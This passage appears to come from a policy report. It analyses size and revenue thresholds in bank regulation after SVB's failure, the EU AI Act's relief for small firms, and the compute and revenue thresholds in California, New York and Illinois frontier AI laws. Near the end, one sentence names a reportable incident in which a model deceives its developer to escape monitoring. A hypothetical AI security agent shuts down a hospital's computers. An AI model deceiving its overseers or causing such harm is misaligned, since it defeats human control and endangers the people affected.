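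Accounting rules kept most of SVB's losses out of its reported capital. A bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures can value it at roughly what it paid. At the end of 2022, the bonds SVB intended to keep to maturity had lost about $15.1 billion in market value, and those it classed as available for sale had lost another $2.5 billion. Before tax, these paper losses were larger than the $13.7 billion of core capital SVB had to absorb losses.

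Managers had warnings, because the bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, it got back within the limits by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay. Around the same time, it removed hedges that would have protected it from rising rates.

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise $2.25 billion from investors. The next day, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. SVB's managers expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, which would have brought the total to about 85% of deposits. California's regulator closed the bank that morning. The government then guaranteed all its deposits, including uninsured ones, because it feared the panic would spread.

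### Would the earlier rules have saved it?

The Federal Reserve concluded that the changes of 2018 and 2019 had weakened the framework for a bank like SVB. It calculated that SVB would have fallen short of the full liquidity ratio in every month from March 2022. In December, the ratio was about 91%, a shortfall of $8 billion in liquid assets, and by February 2023 it was 83%, a shortfall of $14 billion. More capital and liquidity would have made the bank more resilient. But the Federal Reserve doesn't say that the old rules would have prevented the failure, and it warns that the causes of a single event are hard to separate.

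Russo, then chief economist for the Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, argues that the old rules wouldn't have prevented SVB's collapse. By one outside estimate, the liquidity rule would have assumed withdrawals of $71 billion over 30 days, so SVB would have needed $71 billion in liquid assets for a ratio of 100%. It faced withdrawals of $142 billion in two days. To meet them all, it would have needed a ratio of 200%, twice the most the law has ever required of the biggest banks. American Action Forum's *Biden Regulatory Rollback Would Not Prevent Another SVB* takes the same view and notes that Daniel Tarullo, who ran bank regulation at the Fed under President Obama, agreed that restoring the old rules wouldn't have prevented the collapse.

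Russo also tries to estimate the benefit of the old rule. The model treats the quarterly growth of SVB's deposits as a random draw from a bell curve fitted to data since 2001. In a stressed quarter, with no growth trend and four times the usual variance, the chance that withdrawals exceed the bank's liquid assets is 0.7%. Meeting the full ratio would have lowered that chance by about 0.6 percentage points. Russo considers this a slight improvement, but it removes most of the risk in the model. The model also assumes that one customer's withdrawal never prompts another's. Even in the stressed version, the run of March 2023 lies more than 11 standard deviations from the average, which makes it practically impossible. The model therefore can't show how much the old rule would have helped in such a run.

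The 200% calculation is much stronger, but it assumes the run would still have happened. The Fed argues that the old rules might have changed what happened before the run. SVB would have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter, so investors and depositors might have noticed the weakness while there was time to fix it. SVB might also have raised capital in 2021, when its shares were near their peak, instead of during a panic.

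Other details support the critics. Mortgage bonds and government bonds count as liquid assets, so SVB could have met the liquidity rule by buying more of the kinds of asset that lost value. The old capital rule would have counted the losses on bonds available for sale, but not the far larger losses on bonds held to maturity. It would have reduced SVB's core capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still a little above the average for its peers. In the Fed's main stress scenario for 2022, interest rates fell. If SVB had reduced its foreign business, it would have been subject only to the 70% liquidity rule, which it would have met.

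The earlier rules would probably have made SVB somewhat safer and its weaknesses more visible, but relaxing them doesn't explain much of its failure. There is a stronger case that lighter supervision contributed to it.

### What supervisors knew

Supervisors had noticed many of the problems. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve. From July 2022, it repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test. This broke a regulation that did apply to it, but both the bank and its supervisors described the shortfall as "operational". Supervisors then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its risk management, and SVB collapsed before they delivered it.

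Some of this delay came from the tiering. While SVB was in the Fed's class for regional banks, about eight people supervised it, and their scheduled hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. The team grew to 20 in 2021, but it inherited a satisfactory rating and hesitated to contradict it so soon. Staff didn't want to appear to impose big-bank standards early. They told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and collect more evidence before acting.

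A second inquiry places more responsibility on the supervisors. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, commissioned it from the consultancy Starling Trust Sciences and announced its first findings in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026), Bowman said supervisors had known of SVB's major vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed and hadn't acted appropriately.

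A letter to the Fed's inspector general, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), questions the need for the inquiry after at least three earlier government reviews. It also raises the consultancy's connection to Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice chair for supervision when it wrote the tailoring rule. In *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, the firm's founder told American Banker that its focus was "on facts, not politics". Readers can accept the inquiry's main finding so far without trusting the firm, because the Fed's 2023 review also described supervisors who saw problems and moved too slowly.

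### Fixed costs, variable costs and a split verdict

In *Proportionality in the European Banking Law* (2023), the law scholars Arrigoni and Restelli use the case of Silicon Valley Bank to examine which duties small banks should be exempt from. They conclude that all banks should face the same capital and liquidity requirements, but that supervision can be lighter for small ones.

Like Bradford, the scholars justify relief by fixed costs. Calculating a complicated ratio and reporting it to the regulator are largely fixed costs, so a small bank can reasonably ask for a simpler formula and a shorter form. But the capital itself is a variable cost, and the requirement is already proportionate, since a bank with a hundredth of the risky loans needs a hundredth of the capital. The scholars therefore see lowering the requirement for small banks as a political choice to help those banks, which economies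 of scale can't justify.

The EU mostly follows this division. Its small banks must meet the full liquidity coverage ratio and hold capital against interest-rate risk, but they file simpler reports and can go three years between full supervisory reviews. In between, supervisors check key indicators every quarter. SVB wouldn't have qualified for this lighter treatment, since the EU classes every bank with more than €30 billion in assets as large.

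Arrigoni and Restelli defend lighter supervision by arguing that SVB's supervisors lacked judgment, not opportunities to look. The supervisors had issued plenty of findings but underestimated how serious the problems were. This argument is only partly convincing, because the Fed gave SVB limited liquidity reviews under its guidelines for smaller firms and didn't examine the bank's interest-rate risk thoroughly until it was too late. More visits might not have helped if supervisors were unwilling to act, but a deeper examination in 2020 could have shown them why they should, if they were open to acting.

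An argument against uniform capital rules is that the failure of a €200 billion bank can threaten other banks, while the failure of a €1 billion bank rarely does. The scholars say that a risk is the same whichever bank bears it, which is true for the bank's own creditors. The threat to other banks would justify extra capital for the largest banks, which Basel III already requires, rather than less for the smallest.

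### American policy since the failure

In March 2023, the Biden administration urged regulators to restore the stricter liquidity rules and annual stress tests for mid-sized banks. That July, the regulators proposed requiring all banks with at least $100 billion in assets to count paper losses on bonds available for sale, as the largest banks already did. They never finalised that version of the plan.

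Policy has since moved towards more relief. The Fed's agenda at the end of 2025 included raising size thresholds it considered outdated and tailoring more rules for community banks, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025). The proposal to cut the community bank leverage ratio to 8% is part of the same programme. The smallest banks can still meet a high leverage ratio instead of following complicated rules, and Beissinger and colleagues described this as the American approach in September 2026.

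For larger banks, the Fed's lessons have been mainly about supervision. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that Bowman cited the SVB inquiry while describing a restructuring of the Fed's oversight in testimony published on 30 November 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*, adds that Bowman used the first findings to argue for new reporting practices among supervisors. Lighter written rules may reduce safety only slightly if supervisors do act sooner. Otherwise, the relief removes rules that would have applied without anyone having to use judgment.

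### Did the thresholds move anything?

SVB is poor evidence of migration. Its deposits grew because venture capital was booming and interest rates were low, not because start-ups wanted a bank that was exempt from a liquidity ratio. But lighter duties may have made it easier for the bank to grow, which would also satisfy the migration argument's third premise. SVB had about $57 billion in assets at the end of 2018, just above the old threshold, so the new law lifted the stricter standards when they would have begun to matter. Nobody has shown how fast SVB would have grown under the old rules.

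The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set important thresholds for banks at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks close to these thresholds behaved differently afterwards, in ways that suggest they wanted to avoid or delay crossing them. As with the livestock farms, this evidence is about size and doesn't measure harm. A bank that stops growing at $9.9 billion makes fewer loans, and the customers it turns away may go to a bigger bank with stricter rules.

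The $10 billion threshold is also hard to interpret because several rules begin there. A bank that crosses it comes under a federal consumer regulator and loses an exemption from the cap on debit-card fees, which can cost it millions of dollars a year. A bank may therefore stay below the threshold to protect its card income, not to avoid the safety rules. Other banks may merge so that they are large enough to spread the new costs. Arrigoni and Restelli see such mergers as a reason against heavy rules for small banks, because they create banks whose failure is harder to manage.

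### Lending outside the banks

The clearest evidence of movement in finance concerns lenders outside bank regulation. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2018) reports that shadow banks' share of new American mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. The paper uses "shadow bank" to mean a lender that takes no deposits and so escapes most bank rules, including capital requirements.

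One possible cause was the tougher rules banks faced after the crisis. Another was technology, because some of the new lenders handled the whole application online. To separate the two, the economists compared counties where the new burdens on banks were heavier with counties where they were lighter. Higher capital requirements, for example, affected some banks more than others, and those banks did more of their business in some counties. Where local banks were under more pressure, banks cut their lending more, and shadow banks replaced part of that lending.

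This is the kind of comparison that was missing for NECC and SVB. It shows activity leaving a regulated tier where regulation became heavier, while online lending was available everywhere. Using a model of the whole market, the economists estimate that regulation accounts for about 60% of the growth in shadow banks and technology for about 30%. The split depends on the model's assumptions, but the county comparison supports a substantial role for regulation.

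The study measures who made the loans but doesn't estimate how much risk moved with them, so it doesn't show whether total harm rose. Shadow banks replaced only part of the lost lending, so some risky loans may never have been made. These lenders also have no depositors to start a run. But they depend on short-term credit, often from banks, and sell most of their loans with some form of government guarantee, so taxpayers still bear part of the risk.

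The lending did not move to small firms either. Some shadow banks are among the largest mortgage lenders in the country, and they fall outside bank rules because of how they fund themselves. Abolishing every concession to small banks would not bring these loans back under those rules.

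## What the EU AI Act relaxes for small firms

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives small firms mostly the same duties as large ones, but it lets them do less paperwork and caps their fines at lower amounts. The Act classifies AI mainly by what people use it for and by the model behind it, so a firm's size affects how it complies more than whether it has to.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation postpones many duties for everyone and gives small mid-caps some of the relief that SMEs already had. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A small mid-cap is too large to be an SME but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129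 million, according to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*.

### How the Act sorts AI

The amended AI Act has five main groups of rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text with the changes marked.

| Class | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | A system built to make sexual images of people without their consent | Nobody may sell it, or use it for that purpose at work |
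| High-risk systems | Software that screens job applicants | Risk management, testing, documentation, human oversight and incident reports |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots and deepfake generators | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or its output |
| General-purpose models | The model behind a chatbot | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
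| General-purpose models with systemic risk | A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | All of the above for models, plus adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

None of these classes depends on how many people a firm employs. Under the Act, a firm is a provider if it puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name, and a deployer if it uses a system in its work.

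Both sellers of the security agent from the earlier example are therefore providers. Their product probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing but not tools for probing computer networks. If it isn't, the high-risk rules don't require either the 20-person firm or the 20,000-person firm to test the agent, report break-ins or pay for an audit, so the smaller firm doesn't need an exemption.

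Software that screens job applicants is a high-risk product under the EU AI Act. Most of the Act's relief for small firms is for providers of high-risk products like this.

### Lighter paperwork

| Relief for providers of AI systems | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation (Article 11) | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management scaled to the firm's size (Article 17) | Yes | Yes |
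| Simplified version of some parts of quality management (Article 63) | Only without partner or linked firms | No |
| Priority in national test schemes (Article 62) | Yes | No |
| Priority in the EU-level test scheme (Article 57) | Yes | Yes |
| Lower fees for outside assessment (Article 62) | Yes | No |
| Lower cap on fines (Article 99) | For every breach | For every breach except prohibited practices |

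The provider of a high-risk system has to write technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. SMEs and small mid-caps may use a simplified form, which the European Commission has to design and outside assessors must accept. The simplified form still has to cover every item the Act lists for the documentation.

Providers also need a quality management system, with written procedures for tasks such as testing, handling data and reporting incidents. Article 17(2) lets them scale it to the size of their organisation. A large vendor might have a department for each procedure, while one engineer might handle several at a vendor with 12 staff. But the same paragraph requires every provider to respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required" for its system to comply. A small vendor can therefore write a shorter test procedure, but it can't test less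 thoroughly, because the required result depends on the system's risk. New South Wales treats small employers in much the same way.

Article 63 once let only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, simplify parts of their quality management. It now covers all SMEs, and the Commission has to write guidelines on which parts they may simplify. They must still meet the duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Small providers also have to report serious incidents on the same schedule as large ones, normally within 15 days, but within ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Small compounding pharmacies in the United States, by contrast, have no duty to report side effects to the FDA.

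A firm can't use Article 63 if it has partner or linked enterprises, which are roughly companies that own a large stake in the firm or that the firm owns a large stake in. A large vendor therefore can't get this relief by moving its hiring tool into a subsidiary with 12 staff.

Relief of this kind fits Bradford's analysis better than an exemption, because it reduces the fixed cost of a rule and tries to keep the benefit. In the earlier example, a rule with a fixed cost of €200,000 and a net benefit of €2 per user was worthwhile only above 100,000 users. If a simpler form cut the fixed cost to €120,000, the rule would be worthwhile above 60,000 users and would protect more people. This assumes the simpler form protects them just as well, which nobody can yet check for the AI Act because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

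One duty became weaker for firms of every size. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026, they only have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge. The amending regulation justifies this change partly by the burden on smaller enterprises.

### Test schemes and fees

Each EU country must have at least one "regulatory sandbox" by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. In a sandbox, a firm develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. SMEs with an office or branch in the EU get priority in the national sandboxes and can normally take part for free. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may open an EU-level sandbox and would have to give priority to both SMEs and small mid-caps.

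Authorities can't fine participants in a regulatory sandbox under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Participants remain liable for any damage they cause, and the authority can stop a test if its risks can't be adequately reduced. This relief is unusual because it brings a small firm more supervision. An official who sees the product early may notice a danger that the firm's own staff missed. Large firms can also apply for the sandbox and receive the same protection from fines.

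Assessors must also charge SMEs lower fees, taking account of their size and the size of their market. But among the uses on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems such as face recognition currently involve outside assessors. The discount therefore doesn't help vendors of hiring tools, for example, who check their own compliance.

### What the fines add up to

The Act caps an SME's fine at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, while a large firm can be fined up to the higher of the two. The figures are €35 million and 7% for prohibited practices, €15 million and 3% for breaches of most duties on high-risk systems and transparency, and €7.5 million and 1% for giving authorities false information.

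| Firm | Prohibited practice | Breach of high-risk or transparency duties | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME with €2 million turnover | €140,000 | €60,000 | €20,000 |
| SME with €50 million turnover | €3.5 million | €1.5 million | €500,000 |
| Small mid-cap with €100 million turnover | €35 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| Large firm with €1 billion turnover | €70 million | €30 million | €10 million |

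The final law has a separate paragraph for small mid-caps, which gives them the lower maximum fine for every breach except a prohibited practice. The European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have extended the reduced fines for SMEs to small mid-caps, according to Cuatrecasas.

The regulation gives no reason for this. Its preamble states only the general principle that relief should extend to small mid-caps where appropriate, without undermining the Act's level of protection. Lawmakers may have reasoned that relief is meant to ease administrative burdens, and that a firm rarely needs a compliance department to avoid a prohibited practice. That reasoning would apply equally to SMEs, but their lower cap dates from the original Act, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged.

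The regulation aims to smooth the transition from SME to small mid-cap, but it does so only for ordinary breaches. If a firm's turnover rises from €50 million to €51 million as it leaves the SME class, its maximum fine for an ordinary breach rises from €1.5 million to €1.53 million. Its maximum fine for a prohibited practice rises from €3.5 million to €35 million, which is 69% of its turnover. That maximum stays at €35 million until turnover passes €500 million, when 7% of turnover becomes the larger sum, so growing mid-sized firms face the highest maximum fines relative to their revenue.

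On a literal reading, the lower cap also means that a start-up or other SME with no turnover in the previous year can't be fined under these provisions, because seven per cent of zero is zero. National authorities could still use warnings and other measures.

### Whether such fines deter

Suppose an SME's whole business is a prohibited app, with a turnover of €2 million and a profit of €600,000 a year. If a regulator were certain to catch it and impose the maximum fine of €140,000, the firm would still keep €460,000 of the first year's profit. With a 25% chance of that fine, the expected cost is €35,000.

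More generally, let *m* be such a firm's profit as a share of its turnover and *p* the chance of a maximum fine that year. The fine deters the firm only if

*m* < 0.07 × *p*.

Turnover doesn't appear in the formula, so growing within the SME class doesn't change whether the fine outweighs the profit. If detection is certain, the fine is larger only when the profit margin is below 7%. If the chance of detection is 25%, the expected fine is larger only when the margin is below 1.75%, and few people would start a software business with a margin that low.

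A large firm risks a larger fine for the same app because the fine depends on all its revenue. If a company with a turnover of €1 billion earned the same €600,000 from the app, it would risk a fine of €70 million. A 1% chance of that fine would cost it €700,000 on average, more than the app earns.

Raising the cap on fines for SMEs would help only up to a point, because a firm can't pay more than it has, which is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described. A firm with assets of €500,000 can't pay €35 million, but it could pay €360,000 more than the €140,000 cap allows. With a 25% chance of a fine, removing the cap would raise the expected fine from €35,000 to €125,000, still well below the profit.

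Besides fining a provider, a national authority can order it to fix, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, normally within 15 working days. If the provider doesn't, the authority must restrict or ban sales in its country. For a firm with a single illegal product, losing it is a much bigger threat than the fine. This threat works better against a company with a known address than against an anonymous website that can reopen under another name.

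It is less clear that the fines are too low for an ordinary hiring-software vendor, which profits from a legal product and saves only the cost of compliance by breaking the rules. If skipping a €50,000 test risks a €60,000 fine, the vendor saves money on average unless the chance of a fine is above 83%. But it may lose customers who need a compliant product, since employers that use high-risk systems have their own duties.

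The lower cap also makes outsourcing attractive to large companies, and this may be the most likely form of migration under the Act. A company with a turnover of €1 billion that sells a high-risk system under its own name risks a fine of up to €30 million for failing to meet a provider's duties. If it instead uses a system that a supplier with a turnover of €2 million sells under the supplier's name, the supplier is the provider and risks at most €60,000. The large company still has a deployer's duties, such as human oversight, and can be fined for neglecting them, but the duty to make the system safe rests with a firm that has much less to lose.

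### A ban for firms of every size

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that both Parliament and the Council added a ban on non-consensual sexual imagery during the negotiations. In member states' comments published by the Council of the European Union, Ireland supported using the amendments to ban both kinds of material, while Finland worried that new prohibitions would delay the rest of the package.

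The ban covers a provider that intends its system to make such material, as with "nudification" apps that undress people in photographs. It also covers a provider whose system isn't meant for this but foreseeably and repeatedly does it without significant technical modification, if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

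The preamble lists possible safeguards, including removing harmful images from training data, training a model to refuse requests, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. Which safeguards are reasonable depends on the system and how the provider distributes it. Adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The ban applies equally to firms with few staff or little money. A two-person company that can't afford adequate safeguards for its image generator can't lawfully sell it in the EU.

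Lawmakers attached this duty to the product, so moving a nudification app to a small subsidiary or releasing it under an open-source licence doesn't make it legal. The maximum fine does depend on the firm's size. It is €140,000 for a firm with a turnover of €2 million, and at least €35 million for a large firm that sells the same app.

The ban still has limits, and some of them help the smallest actors. The Act's definition of selling or supplying a product, which includes giving it away, covers only commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a tool for free may therefore fall outside it. The Act also doesn't bind people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Criminal law may apply to them instead, and victims can use national laws on privacy and the right to their own image. (A later section examines who runs harmful AI services in practice.)

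### Who decides that a system is high-risk

Several provisions of the Act that apply regardless of a firm's size may leave larger gaps than the relief for small firms. For example, a provider whose product is on the list of high-risk uses can avoid the high-risk duties if it decides that the product doesn't pose a significant risk, perhaps because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption, so a tool that scores job applicants on their personal traits still counts as high-risk.

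The provider itself decides that its system isn't high-risk, before any official has seen the product. It must write down its assessment, give it to a national authority on request and register the system in a public EU database. Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed dropping the registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it and asked for less information. The final law removed two entries from the registration form, including the summary of why the provider thinks its system isn't high-risk.

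This matters more than a short form for small firms. The public can still see that a vendor has classed its product as low-risk and which condition it relied on, but can no longer read its reasons. An authority can examine the system and reclassify it, but only if someone first suspects a mistake. Multinationals can make the same self-assessment as start-ups, probably with better legal help.

### Open-source models and the compute threshold

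The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. Developers of open general-purpose models do not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities or for firms that build on their models, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The documentation exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

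The open-source exemption removes little direct safety work, because the Act doesn't require adversarial testing for closed models without systemic risk either. Requirements differ more between models with and without systemic risk, a distinction based mostly on computing power.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The threshold doesn't depend on headcount or revenue, unlike some of the American thresholds in the next section, but most small developers still fall below it because training on this scale is expensive.

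A model trained with less computing power than the threshold can also be dangerous, and more so as training methods improve. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below it as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include test results and how many businesses and people use the model. A small company with a powerful model could therefore face the full duties, as it should if duties depend on risk.

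Bank regulators have similar discretion, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were too slow to use theirs. The AI Office has a harder task because developers don't have to notify it of models below the threshold. Designation is also likely to come after release, by which time people may have copied an open-weight model thousands of times.

If both sellers of the security agent rent a model with systemic risk, its developer has to test the model and reduce serious dangers, which may stop some attacks. If they use an open-weight model that is below the threshold and that the Commission hasn't designated, the Act may not require anybody to check whether it can break into a hospital's network. Abolishing every concession to SMEs would not close this gap.

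### Small model developers and firms that modify models

Small developers of general-purpose models get less relief than small sellers of AI systems. The preamble to the 2024 Act says small and medium-sized firms should have simpler ways to comply with the duties on model developers. The articles are less specific, letting developers show compliance by following a code of practice whose reporting commitments must reflect differences in size and capacity.

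Small model developers don't get the lower cap on fines that the Act gives other small firms. For an intentional or negligent breach, they can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A model developer with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, while a hiring-software vendor of the same size could be fined up to €60,000. The Commission must take proportionality into account, so a small developer is unlikely to face the maximum. The Act is still stricter with small model developers, whose work can end up in many other products.

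Firms often modify another company's model before they use it. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating such a firm as the provider of a new model if its changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the changes would have to take more than 10^25. This threshold spares small firms that adapt a model to legal documents or customer service from being treated as providers of a new model.

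The one-third threshold also exempts firms that use little computing power to make a model more dangerous. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less than a third of the computing power used to train it. Computing power works reasonably well as a filter for new models but badly for modified ones, because the amount used for a change is a poor guide to its effect. The original developer must still assess and reduce systemic risks from its model's use, but it can't restore safeguards on copies that other people control.

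The rules for systems are better on this point because they apply however little computing power a change takes. A firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use. The original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A small firm that adapts a chatbot to screen job applicants therefore takes on the full high-risk duties, though with lighter paperwork because of its size.

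### The delay

The duties on high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date moved by a year to 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, the dates moved because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and complying without them would have cost much more.

Until the Act's delayed high-risk duties take effect, no firm has to meet them, whatever its size. The concessions in Articles 11, 17 and 63 only make these duties easier to carry out. Other laws, such as those on data protection, discrimination and product safety, still apply.

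Some products can stay exempt even after the delay ends. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The amendments clarify that selling one unit before then also exempts later units of the same type and model. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without meeting the duties. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

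This gives firms of every size a reason to launch early, much as a size threshold gives them a reason to stay small. It also discourages them from redesigning old products, even if the new designs would be safer. Software vendors usually change their products often, so many will lose the protection fairly soon. A cluster of launches just before December 2027 would be a sign that firms were avoiding the duties, though some would have launched then anyway.

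### Who checks compliance

The amendments indirectly divide supervision by company size. The AI Office alone now supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

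A small firm that builds its product on another company's model usually answers to a national authority. These authorities' powers include access to training data and, as a last resort, source code. The Act requires governments to give them enough money and enough staff who understand AI. But in July 2026, two years after the original Act, lawmakers gave delays in setting up these authorities as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. Small firms could therefore get lighter supervision in countries with weak authorities, even though the Act doesn't provide for it.

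Authorities that are short-staffed or busy can also approve risky tests without reviewing them. A provider that wants to test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox must send its plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't allow silent approval. Two conditions limit the harm: the people involved normally have to give informed consent, and the provider must be able to reverse the system's decisions.

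### How small firms and others responded

The European Parliament adopted the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The large majority suggests that few members thought the package seriously weakened protection, although the abstentions show that many weren't keen on it.

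Small AI companies had mostly wanted the changes. The German AI Association (2026) called them a necessary correction to rules that had disproportionately burdened start-ups, SMEs and small mid-caps, and cited the Commission's forecast of up to €5 billion in savings by 2029. It disliked the Commission's plan to make the start of the high-risk duties depend on a later decision, because companies couldn't plan around it, but the final law has fixed dates.

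European Digital Rights, a network of civil society groups, opposed the wider package of digital reforms as a retreat from existing rights. The EU's two data protection bodies gave lawmakers a joint opinion on the AI proposal in January 2026. On one data protection issue, the Commission proposed letting firms use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when "necessary" to look for bias in AI. Parliament and the Council restored the stricter test of "strictly necessary", as Lewis Silkin notes. Like the dispute over registration, this one concerned protecting people from firms of every size.

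## Revenue and compute thresholds in American frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models using the same two thresholds. A compute threshold determines whether the law applies to a developer, and a revenue threshold determines how much the developer has to do. Unlike the EU AI Act, whose duties for the most powerful models don't depend on revenue, the American laws excuse some developers from safety duties because they earn little. The migration argument is an objection to this kind of relief.

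California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. So does Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The California, New York and Illinois laws all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duties below come from the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence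 Safety Measures Act*.

| Developer | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 operations | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Any frontier developer | Basic report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading claims about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | Same, but incident reports within 72 hours and no whistleblower rules | Same as California, but incident reports within 72 hours |
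| Large frontier developer, in addition | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; regular reports to the state on risks from internal use | Same, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |

### What smaller frontier developers must do

Commentators disagree about whether smaller frontier developers have to report incidents. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers. So does Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, in *More on SB 53*, a critique written before the bill passed.

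California's incident-reporting rules cover smaller frontier developers as well as large ones. Section 22757.13 requires "a frontier developer" to report any critical safety incident within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Lawmakers wrote "large frontier developer" where they wanted to bind only the bigger companies, as with reports on internal use. New York and Illinois follow the same pattern.

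The confusion may come from the section on penalties, which lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under that section. The New York law has the same limit, as does the version of SB 315 that Illinois's Senate passed, according to the Illinois General Assembly. In California, an employee who reports the breach can sue if the company retaliates, and the Act leaves remedies under other laws intact. Even so, whether a smaller developer reports an incident depends largely on its goodwill.

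Few incidents have to be reported in any case. A critical safety incident must involve a frontier model, and most kinds require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a cause such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. The one kind that requires no harm occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the security agent from the earlier example runs on a frontier model and shuts down a hospital's computers for a day, costing the hospital $20 million but injuring nobody. The model's developer, large or small, probably wouldn't have to report it.

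The basic report on a new model also requires little. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use, but it need not mention danger. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

The most important difference between the tiers is that only large developers must write a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, secures its models against theft and decides whether to release them. A large developer that does not follow its own framework faces a fine. Premise 1 of the migration argument, that duties in the lower tier fall short of the danger, therefore looks fairly strong here.

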